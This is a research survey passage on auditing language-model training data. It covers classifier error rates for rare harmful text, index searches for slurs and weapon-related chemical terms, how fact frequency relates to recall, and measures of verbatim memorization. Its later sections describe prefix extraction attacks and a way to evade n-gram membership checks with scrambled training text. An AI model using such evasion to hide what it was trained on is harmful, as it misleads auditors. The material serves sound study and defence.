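FineWeb has a higher proportion of toxic text about self-harm than Common Crawl, even though FineWeb is filtered for quality. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl contains more shopping pages, which quality filters tend to remove. Removing them raises the proportion of everything left, which may explain part of the difference.

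To test the labelling, two experts read 491 pages. They agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's toxic labels (its precision), and GPT-4o identified 79% of the pages they judged toxic (its recall). It did worse on hate and violence, with a precision of 73% and a recall of 61%, partly because it did not reliably distinguish reports of hateful acts from support for them. But the test set had a high share of difficult and harmful pages, and up to a third of the set was toxic. Precision depends on how common the category is, so the 87% may not hold for the web as a whole.

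### When the category is rare

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, and 100,000 of them (0.01%) contain the text a researcher is looking for. A classifier finds 90% of these and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It flags 90,000 documents correctly and about 10 million by mistake. The researcher would report a share of about 1%, a hundred times too high, and fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged documents would be correct.

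If p is the true share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the classifier flags a share

q = r·p + f·(1 − p).

When p is much smaller than f, q is close to f whatever the corpus contains. In principle, the researcher can correct for this by computing p = (q − f)/(r − f), but a small error in f can then greatly change the result. In the example, using 0.99% for f instead of the true 1% would give 0.021%, twice the true share. Measuring f that precisely would take about a million hand-labelled documents. Checking a sample of the flagged documents, as the studies of phone numbers did, takes much less labelling but gives no information about what the classifier missed.

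How much such errors matter depends on how the labels are used. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored 500 billion tokens of Dolma 3 with a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a project on filtering harmful training data. The classifier rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5. Documents rated 3 or higher made up 5.5% of the tokens. Minder and colleagues used the ratings to choose documents for added moral commentary. They also added commentary to an equally large random sample of benign documents, so a wrongly flagged document would have done little harm to their experiment. The 5.5% figure is less reliable as an estimate of how much harmful text Dolma 3 contains, because it includes documents flagged by mistake and leaves out harmful ones the classifier missed.

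*Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) reports many false positives in a search for texts that reveal an identifiable person's medical history, disability or involvement in a crime. The best classifier scored above 95% on every measure in tests where one text in ten was a true case. But only about 46% of its detections were right when it was run on about a million web texts that mention someone by name, where an earlier search with language models had found roughly one case in 900. Most of the false positives were on a related subject, such as care for disabled people, but revealed nothing about an identifiable person. Minamoto and colleagues had first removed the training texts, including known true cases, which probably lowered the score somewhat.

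### What a full search adds

Sampling works well for common categories but can easily miss rare text. In a sample of a million pages with a toxic share of 2.1%, chance shifts the estimate by only about 0.03 percentage points, far less than the labeller's mistakes do. But if only one page in the corpus contains a particular text, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. Even if a hundred pages contain it, the sample misses all of them more than a third of the time.

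Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a scan of more than 443 million FineWeb documents that found exactly one page from such a maze. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, used Elasticsearch to index 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from the version of FineWeb2 filtered for the Swiss model Apertus. Only 113 megabytes were in Swiss German, so a 1% sample would have contained very little of it. They searched for slurs and insults in each language. They also searched parts of an English educational corpus for slurs, obscene words and a list of misinformation phrases written by ChatGPT.

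Many of the printed matches are harmless. A rude German phrase for "shut up" appeared in a parody encyclopedia and on a shop page for a mug. The phrase "vaccines cause autism" appeared on pages that assert it, but also on a parenting site and a blog that deny it. A derogatory word for some transgender people matched the name of an investment firm because the index reduces words to their stems.

The study gives examples and search times but doesn't estimate how much of the corpus is harmful. Its average match counts are all below 10,000, the point at which Elasticsearch stops counting by default, so they are probably not full totals. Such an index is useful mainly because it returns the matching pages with their web addresses, so a developer can read them, remove them or block the sites they came from. Blocking sites helps only if the text is concentrated on a few of them. Elazar and colleagues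 found that no single site supplies even 0.05% of C4, whereas the research archive arxiv.org supplies more than 12% of RedPajama.

### Dual-use science

Very few inventories cover dual-use scientific text (legitimate science that could also help someone build a weapon). One exception is *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), which extended the Swiss index to 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used for Apertus. It searched them for 17 chemical terms from a book about chemical weapons that was once freely available online. The terms range from warfare agents to chemicals with many ordinary uses. They also appear in safety sheets, history books and school chemistry, so counting them is a poor measure of how much usable instruction the corpus contains.

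The taxonomy of Mendu and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because it sorts pages by their intent. An accurate virology paper promotes no harm, so it would count as safe or topical, and Mendu and colleagues recommend keeping such pages. To inventory dual-use text, experts would need to judge how much each document could help an attacker. Publishing the result in detail would also be risky, because attackers could use a list of the most helpful documents. Developers who filter biology text out of their training data need to make a similar judgement, but they can do so without publishing a list.

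Even a perfect inventory would not show whether a model learned anything from the text. Minder and colleagues trained one of their comparison models on the same documents as their standard model, but ignored the loss on every document rated harmful, so the model received those documents as input but was not trained to predict them. An inventory would be the same for both models.

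## Correlating how often a fact appears with whether a model recalls it

An inventory of a corpus describes the text but not what a model learned from it. The easiest way to connect the two is to count how often the corpus states each fact in a large set, then test which of those facts the model can recall. Models answer questions about frequent facts more accurately, but it is harder to establish how much of the difference is due to frequency itself.

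### Counting documents and plotting accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues used the design that most later studies follow. They took short factual questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they used entity linking to find the main entity in the question and in the answer, then counted the documents that mention both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They sorted the questions into bins by count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100 and so on) and plotted the model's accuracy in each bin.

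The 176-billion-parameter BLOOM answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents in its pretraining data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Each step along the plot multiplies the document count by ten, so steady gains in accuracy require ever larger amounts of text.

Many of the "relevant" documents don't contain the answer. In a hand check of 300, 33% gave enough information to answer the question, 27% gave some, and the rest gave none. If the useful share is about the same in every bin, this error only shifts the curve sideways. Dividing every count by three shifts it by about half an order of magnitude. *NanoKnow* (2026) avoids the problem by counting only documents verified to support the answer. It tested nanochat, a small open model trained on FineWeb-Edu, and found accuracy more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such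 documents as on questions with one to five.

Counting only one of the two entities works less well than counting the documents that contain both. Accuracy rises with either entity's count overall, but Kandpal and colleagues found that neither count predicted accuracy among questions whose two entities occur together in fewer than five documents. This may explain a null result in *MemoReason* (2026), which replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model then answered questions about them. Documents with more frequent names showed no clearly larger drop (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). The study counted each name separately and averaged the counts over each document, so it is a weak test of whether the frequency of facts matters.

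### Common numbers and correct answers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can work out answers it hasn't read. They tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, on multiplying a number below 100 by a number from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% right on average. It was 78 percentage points more accurate when the first number was among the 10% most common in The Pile than when it was among the 10% least common. For addition, average accuracy was 88% and the gap was 17 points.

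Even the rarest of these numbers occurs millions of times in The Pile, so the model was trained on many examples of each. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed confounders. They also found no gap in converting decades to years, which requires only adding a zero and which GPT-J did perfectly when given 16 examples. GPT-J is a small model from 2021, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models.

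### Counting entities instead of strings

Name searches miss indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) marked such mentions throughout English Wikipedia, using hyperlinks, entity linking and software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. The researchers then trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the marked text, so they know at which step each mention appeared in each model's training. More than 97% of the passages their index retrieved were about the right entity. The figure for exact-name search fell to 84% as the number of retrieved passages grew, and ignoring capitals and adding aliases lowered it to 27%.

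The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the count of either one, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common stand-in for popularity. But frequency did not fully determine what the model learned. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps. In total, it learned 8% of the facts that occurred one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred more than 1,000 times. Some of the rare facts may have been lucky guesses, since one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as learned, but guessing doesn't explain why the model forgot frequent ones.

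How a passage mentions a fact may also matter. Among facts mentioned more than ten times, those the model recalled correctly had a slightly higher share of passages that named both entities, rather than referring to either by a pronoun or description.

Different models can also learn different amounts from the same text. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models, a smaller and a larger version of each of four architectures, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both entities of a fact. All eight models recalled between 79% and 89% of the facts with at least 1,024 such sentences. They recalled between 26% and 33% of the remaining facts, and the larger version of each architecture recalled more of these than the smaller one.

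Gottesman and colleagues found the reverse. Larger models recalled more of the facts that occur in at least 100 passages, but barely more of the rarer ones. Differences between the tests probably explain the disagreement. Christoph and colleagues had each model choose from a list of possible answers, so weak knowledge of a rare fact could be enough, and there was little room to improve on frequent ones. The LMEnt models had to produce the answer themselves, which models of every size seldom managed for rare facts.

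### Frequency and the model's internal representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at how models compute facts internally. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns a vector s, which represents Miles Davis, into a vector o, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation passes through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations a single linear formula,

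o ≈ W s + b,

comes close for nearly every subject. They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", and recorded how often such edits worked.

They counted how often about 10,000 terms occurred together in the sequences used to train two OLMo models. Counting across two trillion tokens took 900 processors about a day. The average co-occurrence count for a relation, such as countries and their capitals, correlated at 0.82 with the success of the edits. The counts of subjects alone and answers alone correlated at 0.66 and 0.59. Success rates passed 90% once the average co-occurrence count reached roughly 1,000 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. These thresholds are averages over relations, so they don't show how many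 mentions a model needs to learn one fact.

Merullo and colleagues also used a model to estimate how often terms appear in its pretraining data. They trained a predictor on OLMo's linear formulas and counts, then applied it to GPT-J. For 65% of the answer terms, its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count in The Pile, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. When they trained on GPT-J and applied the predictors to OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Estimates of how often two terms occur together were barely better than always guessing the average.

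Single estimates can be far off. The Pile mentions Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. At best, the method gives a rough idea of how common a group of terms was.

### Facts and skills

Frequency predicts some abilities better than others. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, paired short phrases from test questions with related phrases from their answers, and counted how often each pair shares a document in The Pile. From the counts they computed

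P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count(both in one document) / count(question phrase).

They then measured the rank correlation between these values and the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the same answer phrases. On TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-token phrases and increased with model size. On the knowledge-based subjects of MMLU, it was above 0.25 but fell as the models grew. They found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

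Yet translation improved with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the corpus. The models seem to have learned to translate from those pairs instead of memorizing them, since the larger models produced more pairs that appear nowhere in The Pile. The mathematics result is weaker evidence of the same thing, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small gradient-based check, in which documents containing both phrases of a pair had more estimated influence on the answer than documents containing only the answer phrase. They had the resources to check only 50 documents per question.

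### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Software checked whether each reference exists and whether its details are right, and another model judged whether it is relevant. For 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

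quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the frequency of the topic, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. By these coefficients, making a model ten times larger helps as much as making the topic about 1,600 times more frequent.

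The developers of these models keep their training data secret, so Smith and colleagues could not count anything in it. For S they used the number of works in OpenAlex, a research catalogue, that mention the topic in the title or abstract. S ranges from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas. But a topic with a million papers also has more correct answers than one with 32, so models might do better on it even if they had read about each paper equally often. They acknowledge that S mixes the two effects.

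Comparing within topics avoids some of this problem. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that Llama 3.1 405B named had a median of 806. Other texts mention highly cited papers more often, so we would expect this difference if small models recall only the papers mentioned most often.

The fit treats 384 combinations of model and topic as independent, even though each model and each topic appears in many of them, so its stated uncertainties are too small. Smith co-founded the company that makes the checking software, so his co-authors tested it without him. The software agreed with human judges on 94% of ratings and never accepted an invented reference.

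DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but the pattern agrees with a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, which concludes that scaling has improved average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

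### Using counts to detect wrong answers

If models often fail on rare facts, counting how often text appears in the training data might help to flag hallucinations, answers that a model has made up. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this on the RedPajama-INCITE models. They used a suffix array over 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training data to count n-grams from each question and from the model's answer. They rated each signal by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal. Counts from the question reached only about 0.6 on open-ended questions. The probability that the model gave to its own answer did better on all three question sets.

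They then trained small decision trees to separate right answers from wrong ones, on sets where half the answers were wrong.

| Question set | Accuracy with the answer's probability alone | Accuracy with counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (answers come from a given passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

Counts add little on the first two sets, and some of this small gain may come from the probability of the question, which the second column also uses. The larger gain on NQ-Open is doubtful because a simple cut-off on the answer's probability scored 64.2%, better than the tree in the first column, and all results on this set varied widely between runs. Part of the gain also came from catching cases where the model printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

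Phrase counts are a weak signal partly because many ordinary phrases are missing from the corpus. Zhang and colleagues found that 21% of the four-token sequences in NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token sequences, never occur in the corpus.

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) instead counts how often pairs of entities occur together in the corpus. When a model's answer links two entities that never occur together, the system looks up documents before continuing. A count of zero is strong evidence of an error, but a positive count is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. In 59% to 68% of the errors that the check missed, the two entities occurred together but the model stated the wrong relation between them. For example, a person and a city may appear together on many pages because she died there, while the model says she was born there.

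### Is the count the cause?

Other differences between frequent and rare facts could produce the same rising curve. Suppose a model answers 60% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones correctly, however often the corpus states the answer. If 10% of the questions about rare facts are easy, and 90% of those about frequent facts are, the model's accuracy will be 24% on rare facts and 56% on frequent ones. This nearly matches BLOOM's result, even though the count has no effect in this example.

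Kandpal and colleagues checked in two ways whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text answered these questions more accurately than questions about frequent facts, and so did models given the right paragraph. Questions about rare facts are therefore not harder to understand, but they might still be harder to guess. For example, a model that hasn't learned where a famous company is based can answer "the United States" and will often be right.

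Their retraining experiment also deals with guessing, because it compares answers to the same questions. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency bin, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4) and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did poorly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly weaker overall, but that alone would not explain why the loss was concentrated on frequent facts. The experiment is good evidence that the documents matter, but it can't show how much each additional mention matters, because it removed all the documents about a question together.

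Variety of wording is a second confounder. A fact that appears in 1,000 documents usually appears in many different sentences, and the variety may help more than the repetition. Document counts can't separate the two effects because they don't distinguish copies from separate articles. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had read it in several phrasings. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) trained OLMo 2 7B on generated textbooks, blog posts and question-and-answer pages that restated the same knowledge, with the total number of training tokens fixed. The model tended to recall more when there was more of this generated text (a correlation of 0.68), which suggests that new wordings helped more than rereading old ones.

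How often a fact appears also affects when a model first and last reads it. If N mentions of a fact fall at random points in a training run, the first comes, on average, 1/(N + 1) of the way through and the last comes N/(N + 1) of the way through. A single mention falls halfway through on average, while 999 mentions put the first at 0.1% of the run and the last at 99.9%. If a model slowly forgets what it reads, recall could therefore rise with frequency because the last mention of a frequent fact tends to be more recent, even if repetition had no other effect.

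Studies with checkpoints can separate timing from frequency. Merullo and colleagues found that relations above the threshold usually had a good linear formula whether they reached it early or late in training, so an early start seems to matter little once the count is high enough. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, which also suggests that an early start isn't essential. Neither study holds wording constant. Researchers can control count, wording and timing together only if they write the facts themselves and plant them in the corpus.

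### When a count predicts ignorance

After filtering dangerous text out of a corpus, a developer can most safely conclude that the model doesn't know a fact from that text if the fact is arbitrary. Arbitrary facts, such as a serial number or an obscure person's date of birth, can't be worked out from other knowledge. If a search of all the training data, including mid-training and post-training data, finds no statement of such a fact in any wording or language, the model can only guess.

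A low count is much weaker evidence than a count of zero that a model can't recall a fact. BLOOM still correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had about ten relevant documents, and recalling a quarter of a set of dangerous facts could be a serious safety problem. The recall rate also depends on the model, so a count too low for a model with one billion parameters to recall a fact may be high enough for one with 400 billion.

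Counts can also fail to predict recall when a model can infer the answer or choose it from a short list. In OLMo's training data, a star's name and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average, yet the 7-billion-parameter model named the right constellation 84% of the time after five examples. Merullo and colleagues could not explain how. Hazardous procedures that a model can infer from general science may resemble translation more than trivia. If so, counting the documents that describe them would underestimate what the model can do. The studies in this section measured trivia, references, arithmetic, translation and school subjects, not hazardous knowledge.

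The number of times a fact appears in the training data predicts only whether a model can recall it without looking it up. When Kandpal and colleagues added retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt, accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, and most for rare ones. A model with a search engine may therefore answer questions about published facts that its training data never contained.

When a prompt contradicts a fact that a model has memorized, the model is also more likely to ignore the prompt and give the memorized answer if the fact is frequent in the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found this in tests of 31 models, although the strength of the effect varied between model families. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same in their own models when a prompt stated, for example, that the capital of France is Rome. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives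 a formal account of such errors, in which a frequent association in the training data outweighs the evidence in the prompt. An operator's attempt to correct an outdated fact through the prompt is therefore likely to fail most often when the old version appears many times in the corpus.

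## Matching model outputs against the corpus to measure memorization

Verbatim memorization, the word-for-word reproduction of training text, is easier to trace than factual recall, because anyone with the full corpus can search it for the output. But researchers measure it in several ways, and the same output can count as copied under one measure and new under another.

### Four measures applied to one output

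Suppose a corpus consists of a single sentence, "Jane Doe lives at 12 Mill Lane in York and works as a nurse". A researcher prompts a model with the first four words. The model continues "12 Mill Lane in Leeds and works as a nurse", which differs from the corpus in one of its ten words.

In the oldest test, extraction from a training prefix, the researcher gives the model the beginning of a training passage and compares its output with the text that follows. A string is k-extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the k tokens before it. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) also reports a less strict memorization score, the share of output tokens that match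 the true continuation position by position.

The longest matching span is the longest run of words in the output that occurs anywhere in the corpus, not only in the passage the prompt came from. Near-verbatim recall allows small differences. It joins blocks of words that the output shares with a document if the gaps between them are short, and drops blocks that are too short. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) used this measure to test how much of a book commercial chat models would reproduce, and divided the number of matching words by the length of the book. Barmina and colleagues divide by the length of the output instead. N-gram novelty is the share of the output's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus.

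| Measure | Applied to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact extraction | The output must equal the next ten words | Not memorized |
| Memorization score | Nine of ten words agree, position by position | 0.9 |
| Longest matching span | "and works as a nurse" | 5 words |
| Near-verbatim recall | Blocks of four and five words, out of ten | 0.9 |
| 2-gram novelty | "in Leeds" and "Leeds and" are new, out of nine pairs | 22% new |
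| 5-gram novelty | Only "and works as a nurse" is in the corpus, out of six | 83% new |

The model has memorized nothing under the exact extraction measure, even though its output reveals Jane Doe's street and job. The memorization score can also miss this kind of leak. If the output had been "number 12 Mill Lane in York and works as a", the score would be 0 because every copied word would be one position late, while near-verbatim recall would still be 0.9.

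The choice of measure can also change which of two models appears to have memorized more. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same text, including book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. One model read everything from left to right, while the other read many documents in a rearranged order that teaches a model to fill in a missing middle. Given 100 tokens of an excerpt, the left-to-right model assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 32 tokens in 3,279 cases, against 2,230 for the fill-in-the-middle model. But the fill-in-the-middle model had slightly higher average overlap with the true text (0.198 against 0.190) on a measure that tolerates gaps.

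### What Pythia and The Pile made possible

Biderman and colleagues wanted to help developers predict, before paying for a large training run, whether the model would memorize a particular sensitive passage. They chose the Pythia models for their public data and fixed training order. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

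Small models and early checkpoints can show that a large model is at risk of memorizing a passage, but they can't rule it out. The 12-billion-parameter model memorized 95.6% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter model had memorized, but these were only 19.7% of everything the larger model memorized. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed a fifth of the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorized. Early checkpoints did little better. About 16% of the way through training, the largest model had memorized half of the early sequences it would reproduce at the end, and this share passed 90% only when training was 86% complete.

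Memorization is hard to detect early partly because the strict measure counts a passage as memorized only once the model gets all 32 tokens right. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed individual tokens through Pythia's training and found that much of the memorization forms before step 20,000 of 143,000. The model can already produce many tokens of a passage by then, so tracking tokens gives a much earlier warning.

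Sequences may also pass the strict test for different reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sequences that Pythia reproduces into three groups. Recitation covers text with at least six duplicates in the corpus, such as software licences and Bible verses. Reconstruction covers predictable patterns, such as a repeated word or the series "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model could continue correctly without having been trained on it. Recollection covers the remaining text, which is neither common nor predictable.

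Recitation accounted for most memorized sequences at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of memorized sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Recollection is the most worrying category for privacy because personal details are often rare and hard to guess. But many recollected sequences were legal or religious texts, and Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized small differences between versions of a common text. Some recollection may therefore depend on repetition that an exact count of duplicates misses.

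All these tests prompt the model with a prefix from the training data. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) instead had Pythia write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens with no prompt, then searched The Pile for every n-gram in them. As a human baseline, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after The Pile's data was collected. They did not use The Pile's own held-out documents because a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with the training text.

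| Share of n-grams not in The Pile | 2 tokens | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 8% | 93% | 99% |
| Human text written later | 5% | 98% | 100% |

The model's short sequences were slightly more often novel than people's, but it copied more long ones. Larger models copied more than smaller ones, and sampling settings had an even greater effect. At a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly, the share of ten-token sequences that were novel fell from 93% to 71%. A measurement of how much a model copies therefore means little without the sampling settings.

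### How much models copy without an attack

A prefix attack measures what someone can extract from a model by trying, but not how often the model copies when nobody is trying to make it. Barmina and colleagues built PropMe, a framework for comparing the two, and applied it to three models without post-training: Comma, Olmo 3 32B and DFM Decoder. DFM Decoder is a version of Comma that Danish researchers trained on a further 30 billion tokens, two thirds from the Danish corpus Dynaword and one third from Common Pile.

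They used five kinds of prompt:

- no prompt, only the marker that opens a document
- that marker and one common word, such as "The"
- an everyday sentence written by volunteers for a public collection
- a sentence from a source outside the training data but close to it in content
- the first 50 tokens of a training document (the prefix attack)

Prompting a model with a sentence from its training data would amount to a prefix attack, so the researchers removed every prompt sentence that occurs in the model's corpus. For Dolma 3, they removed 826 of 2,000 short, everyday English sentences. They then generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each combination of prompt type and model-corpus pair, 200,000 in all, and checked each one against the full corpus with their version of OLMoTrace.

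The first figure in the table is near-verbatim recall, averaged over all retrieved documents. The second is the share of outputs with a matching span of at least 50 tokens, excluding spans that only repeat one phrase.

| Prompt | Comma on Common Pile | DFM Decoder on Common Pile | DFM Decoder on Dynaword | Olmo 3 32B on Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035; 17.7% | 0.007; 1.9% | 0.048; 11.0% | 0.025; 41.4% |
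| One common word | 0.034; 10.9% | 0.029; 6.5% | 0.027; 3.3% | 0.012; 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.002; 0.9% | 0.006; 0.6% | 0.001; 0.4% | 0.002; 0.8% |
| Sentence close to the corpus | 0.003; 2.1% | 0.003; 1.4% | 0.003; 2.8% | 0.001; 1.7% |
| Training prefix | 0.029; 13.6% | 0.026; 11.4% | 0.046; 10.1% | 0.009; 9.0% |

Near-verbatim recall was 4 to 57 times lower when the models were prompted with ordinary sentences than with prefixes. With no prompt, the models copied at least as much as under the prefix attack in three of the four pairs. The exception involved DFM Decoder, which mostly writes Danish without a prompt and so rarely matches an English corpus. When given one English word, it copied from Common Pile about as much as under the prefix attack.

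To compare models that copy at very different rates, Barmina and colleagues compute a propensity score,

PM = f_p / (f_p + f_c),

where f_p is the rate of copying under an ordinary prompt and f_c the rate under the prefix attack. A score of 0.5 means that the model copies equally in both settings. For Comma without a prompt, near-verbatim recall gives 0.0353 / (0.0353 + 0.0291) = 0.55, and for Comma with everyday sentences it gives 0.0023 / (0.0023 + 0.0291) = 0.07. The score is purely relative. Rates of 0.001 in both settings give 0.5, and so do rates of 0.4. Without a prompt, only Olmo 3 has a score clearly above 0.5 (0.74, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.81). For Comma, and for DFM Decoder on Dynaword, the data can't distinguish the two settings.

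Most of the unprompted copying was of little consequence. About half of Comma's longest matches were licences and code, and 72 of 100 from Olmo 3 were coding exercises or code. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from Danish newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries. Excluding outputs that look like code lowers Olmo 3's rate of long matches without a prompt from 41.4% to 8.7%, compared with 6.3% for prefixes. But not all of the copying was boilerplate. In 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, the longest match was a passage of at least 50 tokens whose opening occurs only once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% under the prefix attack.

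Comparing each of the attack's outputs only with the document that supplied its prefix would have missed most of the copying. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs gave that document's true next 50 tokens, while 9.0% to 13.6% contained 50 tokens from somewhere in the corpus.

These results apply to models that only continue text. Post-training might make copying more or less common, but Barmina and colleagues did not test its effect. Their sentences are also not a sample of what users type. The researchers did not test requests that give a document's title or author without quoting it, which fall between an ordinary prompt and an attack.

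### Completing text after every exact copy is gone

Studies of extraction often assume that a long, unusual match shows what the model has stored. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that a model that outputs memorized text must have that text encoded in its parameters, since it could not be stored anywhere else. But the text itself may not have been in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed text from the training data, trained again, and tested whether the model could still complete it.

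Researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. The model completed the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences, about 0.05% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences word for word.

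For each surviving sequence that Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched for, they found near-copies that the filter had missed. One sequence came from a genealogy website's page with the question "Where did the English Ragsdale family come from?" The site has the same page for other surnames, so a model trained on those pages needs only to copy the surname from the prompt. A stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token window sharing five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences, removed 31% of the corpus, but the model still produced about 1% of the completions. These were mostly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which Prashanth and colleagues would call reconstruction.

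Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences even though its training data contained no exact copies of them. It was trained on about six times as much text as the original study's model, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the effect clearly occurs in more than one model.

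The results show a problem with the usual definition of membership, which counts a text as part of the training data if it shares at least one n-gram with some training document, for a chosen n. With n = 50, the deleted Ragsdale page is not a member, even though the model learned its wording from near-identical pages. Lowering n to 5 makes nearly every English text a member, since people constantly reuse such short sequences. Both errors are less common at intermediate values of n, but they still occur.

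Someone who knows which n-gram length a checker uses can also evade the check. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have read, such as a newspaper article and a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. They replaced up to half of the tokens with random ones in some versions and randomly changed the case of letters in others. After brief further training on such versions, models could complete the original text, in some cases word for word, even though none of its n-grams of that length appeared in the added data. Even a model with half a billion parameters could do this when every second token was random.

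The finding is also relevant to the Goldfish loss, which Apertus's developers used to reduce memorization. If the corpus contains several near-copies of a passage and training skips different tokens in each copy, the model may be able to reconstruct the whole passage.

### How defenders of matching can reply

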